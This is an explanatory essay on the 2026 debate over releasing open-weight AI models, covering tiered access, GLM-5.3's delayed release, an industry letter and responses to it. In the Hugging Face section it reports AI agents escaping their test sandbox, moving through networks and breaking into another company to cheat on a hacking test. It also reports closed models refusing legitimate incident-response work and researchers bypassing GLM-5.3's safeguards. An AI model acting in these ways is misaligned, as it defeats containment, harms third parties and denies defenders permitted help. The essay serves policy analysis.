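The best-known recent case partly supports them, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's and ran under its supervision. Open weights also help with some research on keeping AI under control.

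Even so, this standard is much less cautious than the framework's standard for misuse. Developers are told to plan for the worst that anyone could do with a modified model, but for loss of control they can wait for evidence. If a downloaded model ever started copying itself from one computer to another, no company could shut down all the copies, and the evidence would arrive too late to affect the release. The omission is less serious because the new framework adopts the older one's red lines for loss of control. A developer who follows both would still test for the danger, but would have no reason to set a stricter limit for an open model than for a closed one.

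### Access in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had proposed something similar in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues suggested tiers of release, in which developers could release a model more openly if they showed that it was safer. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights.

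The main difference from the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is who decides. Tse and colleagues leave the decision with the developer and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Özcan and colleagues see this as the central problem. To illustrate it, they compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as possibly posing a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, with an updated DeepSeek R1, which scored higher on general tests and which anyone could download. They concede that general tests do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk assessment.

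They therefore want common standards. International certification would take too long, so they would start with government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could set thresholds and publish test methods. Specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure would help define the dangers. They model this on the Scientific Advisory Board of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which regularly reviews whether new technology affects the treaty.

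The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Kapoor and Bommasani's framework for marginal risk had placed that burden on those who see a danger. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Supporters of open release fear that such restrictions would concentrate power.

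Özcan and colleagues cite medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers, as a precedent for vetted downloads. The comparison suggests that vetting is workable to administer, but it is less reassuring about leaks, since the first LLaMA leaked even though Meta had approved each applicant.

There are technical ways to share a model without handing over all of it, and Casper and colleagues consider three of them as possible steps towards a full release:

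- The developer can split the model, so that users run some layers on their own machines and the rest stay on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, because the two halves have to exchange data constantly, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.
- The developer can lock the model to particular secure hardware, which many smaller organisations could not afford.
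- The developer can encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Existing systems can practically handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Its developer, Z.ai, co-wrote their framework. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced the model but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had rewarded the model during training for finding software flaws. But the model improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks, which Z.ai had not planned for.

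The model card gives Z.ai's own results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym by 0.7 points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran the tasks once, so the lead could easily be chance. On the two tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored far above GLM-5.2 but clearly below the two closed models.

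Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, who examined it in controlled settings. It then offered the model to customers through its own service, and worked on the safeguards during the two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company presented the release as a benefit to defenders. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. It also acknowledged that it would be unable to control what people did with the weights.

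Greg Brockman of OpenAI was less optimistic. Three days after the announcement, he warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but its own agents had also just shown what such skills can do by using them against Hugging Face.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a report by the German technology site KIberblick. The model card lists many ability scores but no safety test results, so prospective users cannot learn from it what the security partners found or what Z.ai changed. It also does not describe how GLM-5.3 behaves after hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI had tried to determine for gpt-oss.

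Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the new model, under the permissive MIT licence, but it added a restriction for the full GLM-5.3. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that the full model has its own licence, which requires companies that offer it as a service to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a certain level. This may be more useful than a general ban on harmful uses. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes even in compressed form, so many people will use it through a hosting company, and a large hosting company has a reputation and assets to lose. However, the review would not stop a criminal group that can afford its own machines.

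The two weeks gave the security partners a head start, but a short one for anyone with hundreds of flaws to repair, and much shorter than the nine months over which OpenAI released GPT-2, a far weaker model. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, before its partners could have finished their work. A fixed deadline lets people plan, but it puts pressure on the developer to release the weights regardless of what the tests find. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, but they do not say what result would have led it to wait longer.

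The work on safeguards achieved little. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards with simple techniques and concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious people could do, although it could also help defenders. Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, and Z.ai cannot change the downloaded copies.

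## The 2026 letter for open weights and the replies of safety organisations

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, which set off a debate among officials in Washington over whether to let American companies use Chinese open models. More than 270 companies and organisations then signed a letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and several independent writers responded to it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after the officials had spent several weeks on the debate.

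### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking but ranked in the top three on every general and coding leaderboard listed in Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). American officials said Moonshot had achieved this partly by distillation. They accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would effectively cut off American access to a listed company unless a licence was granted.

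Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's chief technology adviser, called distillation vital for making smaller and more efficient models, and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. Axios took this to mean copying through fake accounts or other ways around an American company's terms.

Distillation may not fully explain K3's performance. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think it could, even though his company has every reason to complain of copying. Chips may have mattered too. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House had also said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

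The accusation of theft is separate from the question of open release, because officials could equally make it against a company that kept its weights private. But some of the measures they discussed were aimed at open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises reporting by the *New York Times* that one option was to bar American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Such a ban could have had a large effect, since few businesses can run a model as large as K3 on their own machines.

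China's president, Xi Jinping, presented his country as the champion of openness at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, but his government was reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models. Uren thought the government would not tolerate for long the release of increasingly powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day K3 launched, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had reduced their refusals to see how much they could do.

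The test environment had no direct internet access. It could only install software packages through an intermediate program, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection, then guessed that Hugging Face might have material that would help them cheat on the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack on the company's systems. A malicious dataset made one machine run the attackers' code. The agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm.

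Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first sent them to Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable, whose safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials had to leave the company. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

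Supporters of open weights soon used the incident to argue their case. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited it while accusing the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Hugging Face drew a more limited lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

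Another remedy is to give trusted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face afterwards, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. But a company has to join such a programme before it is attacked, and it may still have to send sensitive data to another company during an emergency. The incident is therefore good evidence that some defenders need a model they control. It can't show whether open release helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacking models were closed. As Uren points out, it also gives an idea of what people could do with an equally capable open model once somebody removed its safeguards.

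### What the letter claims

The letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. The letter does not mention China, although the possible ban on Chinese models clearly prompted it.

The signatories compare AI with software in the 1980s, when programmers who shared their code challenged companies that kept theirs secret. They do not want every model to be open. The original version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) recommends efficient, specialised models for everyday tasks and "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

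Competition is one of their main arguments. If many organisations can build on the same weights, developers have to compete on price and quality, and so do the companies that sell cloud computing, chips and applications. The argument is fairly convincing as it applies to people who use AI. Michele Catasta of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, told Fortune that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. It is less convincing for people who want to build a frontier model, because they would still need the data centres that Widder and colleagues emphasised in 2023.

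Open weights also give customers control. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories could have strengthened this argument with an example from the previous month. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time over security concerns. A business that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model through no fault of its own. This could not have happened with a downloaded model because no one can take it back, which is also what worries opponents of open release.

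The letter's argument about defence is weaker than the Hugging Face case might suggest. Its signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. That is true, but it only shows that defenders benefit from open models. Attackers get the same models, and the signatories do not compare the benefits to each side. A programmer who blogs as antirez makes a better version of the argument. Many people who maintain free software are not part of any trusted-access programme, while a determined attacker can get hold of a frontier model or train an open one further. Restriction could then leave the maintainers with less capable models than the people attacking their software.

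The signatories also say that openness lets many researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as many programmers do with open-source code. The comparison holds only in part, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code to find and correct a mistake. But researchers can experiment on the weights, and some important work on safeguards has depended on this access.

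Finally, the signatories warn against relying on a few closed models, which "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI had just provided an example when its models attacked Hugging Face, which had to begin its defence without knowing whose models they were. But OpenAI could afterwards deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it, which the developer of an open model could not have done. Open weights also do not necessarily end the reliance on a few models, since many products can depend on the same open model.

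The letter acknowledges the main objection, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it asks lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. It does not say which restrictions would not be premature, or whether any ability would be too dangerous to publish. Like Kapoor and Bommasani's framework for marginal risk, the letter puts the burden of proof on those who see a danger, even though nobody can undo a release.

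### Who signed, and why

The letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia published it, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft later closed the list, which never included Anthropic.

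Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia can sell chips to anybody who runs a model, so more models mean more customers. Replit builds its product on other companies' models and benefits when those models are cheap. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes people who asked when Microsoft would open-source Windows and when Nvidia would open-source its own software. He thinks the signatories want openness for the products they buy but not for the ones they sell.

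OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. The *New York Times*, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress called for national rules. OpenAI could hold that view and still sign a letter that never mentions China, so its signature is weak evidence of how it would want the government to treat K3. Forlini suggests that OpenAI signed because it did not want officials deciding which models a company may offer.

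None of this makes the letter's claims false, and the list also includes nonprofits with less to gain, such as EleutherAI. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides kept the discussion shallow. That complaint applies to Anthropic too.

### Amodei's three alternatives to a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied late on 27 July, after several days of pressure to take a position. In a post on the company's website, he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

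His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the army. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious faults. He thought open weights could make this worse, but that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

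Amodei proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. He argued that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise permit. He thought this could bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.
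- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access and customer control, and about competition in some uses. He disagreed that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers. The letter does not quite claim either, and its signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei actually disagrees with them about what to assume before anyone has tested a model. He would test it without assuming anything beforehand.

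Amodei's post doesn't say what should happen to an open model that does badly in testing. If a developer must test a model but may publish the weights whatever the result, the tests protect nobody directly. If a bad result stops the release, the rule bans the most dangerous open models. That ban would be much narrower than the one Amodei rejected, and easier to defend, but he should have said which rule he meant. Alexander makes a similar complaint in his August 2026 essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He calls the statement ambiguous because Amodei praised harmless open models when the industry expected dangerous ones within a year.

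The first two measures would also reduce the supply of strong open models, most of which come from Chinese companies, and slow some of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei indirectly acknowledges the effect on supply by saying that chip controls would hamper the training of models that American law can't reach.

Amodei also says that tests would have to be worldwide to work, and that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has no interest in seeing AI used for biological weapons either. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that a single country could make access to its market conditional on passing tests. But this has the same weakness that Amodei found in a ban, because it controls what law-abiding American businesses use, while a criminal could download the weights from elsewhere.

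### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

In its newsletter *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety disputed the letter's argument about defence more directly. It accepted that defenders can use open models but said that the balance "generally favors attackers". If someone released a deadly pathogen, it argued, an advanced model could help to develop a vaccine, but this would still take a long time, and many people would die in the meantime. Amodei used much the same example and said that defence against such a virus would take several years even in the best case.

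This is persuasive for biology, because a virus copies itself, whereas a vaccine has to pass through trials, factories and clinics, and AI can speed up only some of those steps. But one example is not enough to justify "generally", particularly because the letter's argument was about computer security, where defenders can often distribute fixes quickly.

Events that autumn gave some evidence about hacking. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had argued in a post a few weeks after GLM-5.3's release that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been open-weight in April. He considered the two models comparable, but more than a month after people could download GLM-5.3, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He took this as evidence against people who had predicted a disaster, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin.

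A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) stood by most of his argument but was less sure about the word "fine". He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry deals with software, and thought parts of the safety community had described this change reasonably. He also noted that a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

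Two months without a catastrophe are decent evidence against the most alarming predictions about hacking, but much weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defence. Successful criminals often stay hidden for months, and people use closed models as well as open ones to find software flaws, so it is hard to say how much of the damage or the repair work was due to GLM-5.3. The lack of a hacking disaster is also very weak evidence about biological risks.

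### Mowshowitz's claim that nothing can fix open models

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Anthropic or the Center for AI Safety. He titled one part of his commentary on the letter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He thinks the usual safety argument for open-source software, that many people can inspect it, mostly does not apply to weights.

Whether he is right depends on what "safe" means. If it means that somebody can reliably shut down or correct a model after release, no open model is safe, and no research could change that. But people accept many products that nobody can recall completely, if the likely harm is small. By that standard, a model's safety depends mostly on its abilities. Filtering the training data may keep a model from being much use to a bioterrorist, but nobody has shown that it works for hacking. His claim is therefore strongest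 for models that are very good at hacking, and such models already exist.

He also thought the letter had almost no content, because OpenAI and Google gave up nothing by signing it. Signing did not commit them to publishing anything, but his criticism is a little unfair because the letter helped to change government policy within weeks.

### Are safety organisations neutral?

Some supporters of open weights suspected that AI safety groups were behind the talk of a ban. Alexander replied that most of these groups had "remained quietly neutral", and that he knew of none that focused its campaigning on open weights. He said a few had proposed policies that would rule out open models, but regarded this as collateral damage. He added that he might not be fully up to date.

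The positions of eight organisations give a partial check:

| Organisation | Position or action | Would it stop some open releases? |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Signed the letter | No |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Signed the letter | No |
| Center for AI Safety | Says attackers generally gain more than defenders | The newsletter proposes no rule |
| SaferAI | Opposes open release of dangerous capabilities | Yes |
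| Centre for Future Generations | Wants tiers of access based on common standards | Yes, above a safety threshold |
| Concordia AI | Advises developers to suspend release in its red zone | Yes, if developers follow the advice |
| PauseAI | Wants companies to deploy only models without dangerous capabilities | Yes, though training is its main target |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Wants all AI chips in monitored facilities | Probably, as a side effect |

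Alexander was right that none of these organisations campaigns mainly against open weights. Holly Elmore organised a protest against them outside Meta's office in 2023, but she soon planned to return to the subject of a pause. In these statements, none of the eight organisations asks for a ban on all open-weight models.

Most of these organisations are still not quite neutral, because they object to publishing models above some level of danger. They disagree about where that level is and who should decide. Stephen Casper, who has led much of the technical work on safer open models, said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that taking AI safety seriously means taking the risks of open weights seriously. He also called such models wonderful, terrible and inevitable, and if they are inevitable, there is little point in campaigning for a ban. Some people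 in the field are more alarmed. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post on one of the field's forums, argues that training a model to follow written principles, as Anthropic does with Claude, protects very little once people can retrain it.

The eight organisations have all commented publicly, and they are also a small part of a field of more than a hundred. The rest may have no opinion or may be keeping it private. Many depend on open models for their research, and others may not want a fight with most of the technology industry. Alexander recommends silence partly for that reason, so other groups' silence is poor evidence of what they think.

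### Would a small disaster come first?

Alexander reported neutrality and also argued for it. He believes governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact after one happens, so a group with limited political influence should press for early action only where a response after the first warning would come too late.

He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think crime with open models meets it, because if criminals use the models for hacking, they will do billions of dollars of damage and governments will then ban open weights. Biological attacks are more frightening, but he points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will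 kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything.

He gives the best objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the interval between twofold and thousandfold help. A simple model shows how much depends on this. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per year, and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of at least one attempt is

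P = 1 − e^(−λT)

The rates and intervals below are invented for illustration:

| AI-assisted attempts per year | Interval of 6 months | Interval of 1 year | Interval of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years (0.2) | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |

With one attempt every five years and an interval of a year, the world would get its warning less than a fifth of the time, but with three attempts a year it almost certainly would. Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, so a lower row of the table would apply. He may be right, but no one knows how frequent attempts will be or how long the interval will last. He adds that hacking alone will probably be enough to alarm governments.

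A small attack would also serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that the attacker had used an AI model, and a model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no records with any company. The first serious user may also be competent. A trained biologist can download the same model as a lone amateur, and a model that only doubles the amateur's chances may help the biologist far more.

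The larger problem is that a ban could stop the next model, but the one that had helped with the small attack would remain available, along with everything published before it. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the last model released before the ban cannot help with a much larger attack. This is not a safe assumption, because people can improve a model after its release by training it further or connecting it to better tools.

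He cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of governments ignoring a threat and then reacting to it. So far the reaction has been mild. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act soon afterwards but have not voted on it, and the White House's testing framework leaves out open models. The incident is an imperfect test of how governments react, since the damage was limited and the models were closed. Still, the response is slightly worrying for anyone who relies on governments to act after the first warning.

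The political half of his argument is stronger. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, and the administration gave way to them. A few small nonprofits would probably have lost the same fight, and they would have used up goodwill they needed for other causes, such as audits of closed developers. Neutrality can be a sensible use of limited influence even if the forecast about small disasters is wrong, but in that case it is risky.

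### The argument that closed developers are the nearer danger

On 24 November, danielms (2026) went further in a LessWrong post, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, and argued that open weights were a distraction. danielms sees the main danger as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them, and proposes stopping frontier development, which does not require a ban on open models. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

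The argument's two premises are that open models are not yet capable enough to improve themselves, and that people outside the leading companies lack the computing power for the research even if they have the weights. The models that leading companies use internally, by contrast, are far ahead of any the public can download. Both premises are plausible, and the second fits what Alexander had learned since 2015 about the importance of computing power. Many people in the industry share the concern. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow down automated AI research.

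The argument about priorities is a good one for anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI. It does not address the fear of a pandemic, because a terrorist would not need a self-improving model to cause one. The two problems are also connected, because if the leading companies stopped training and others did not, open developers might catch up within months, and defenders would lose the head start that closed models now give them. A halt would have to cover every developer above a certain level, including those that publish their weights, so it would probably restrict open release in practice. The claim that a halt need not ban existing open models is correct.

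In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same worry about speed. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Gold asked him to support a different law, requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Gold expected this to slow development and accepted that it would cost Anthropic a great deal.

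It might do so, because a company that cannot charge for exclusive access has less reason to spend billions on training. But Gold's law would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, so a developer could respond by keeping its best systems private, where danielms sees the greatest danger. If the developer offered them to customers, everyone else would get them too, including the people Anthropic's filters are meant to stop.

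### From August to December

The industry campaign worked, at least for a while. According to The Decoder, the administration retreated from sanctions and bans after the outcry and concentrated on making American models more competitive. Nvidia had meanwhile started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for computer security and grew to more than 230 members. The government could still act against distillation without a rule on open weights. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models.

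During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Hedlin (2026) argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or else leave the world's users to Chinese ones. The proposal combines two aims that the July debate had mostly treated as opposites. It would help a hospital or a small business that wants a trustworthy open model, but would do less about criminals, who could keep using whichever model had the weakest protections.

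By November both sides were repeating much of what they had written in the summer. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warned that government restriction was a greater risk to innovation and liberty than open models were to security. In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that concentrated power was the greatest danger and that wide access helps people protect their own systems. He said he would change his mind if he had good reason to believe that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. He also said that competition among several closed developers already removes much of the danger of monopoly, and that open weights add to this benefit. If so, the most dangerous models could be kept closed without handing power to one company.

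Forecasts that Chinese developers would soon stop releasing the weights of their best models have not come true so far. In July Transformer expected Chinese companies to stop once their models became dangerous. Uren suspected that the "golden age" of capable open models was ending. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August despite its hacking ability, and in November Moonshot, which American officials had threatened with sanctions, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
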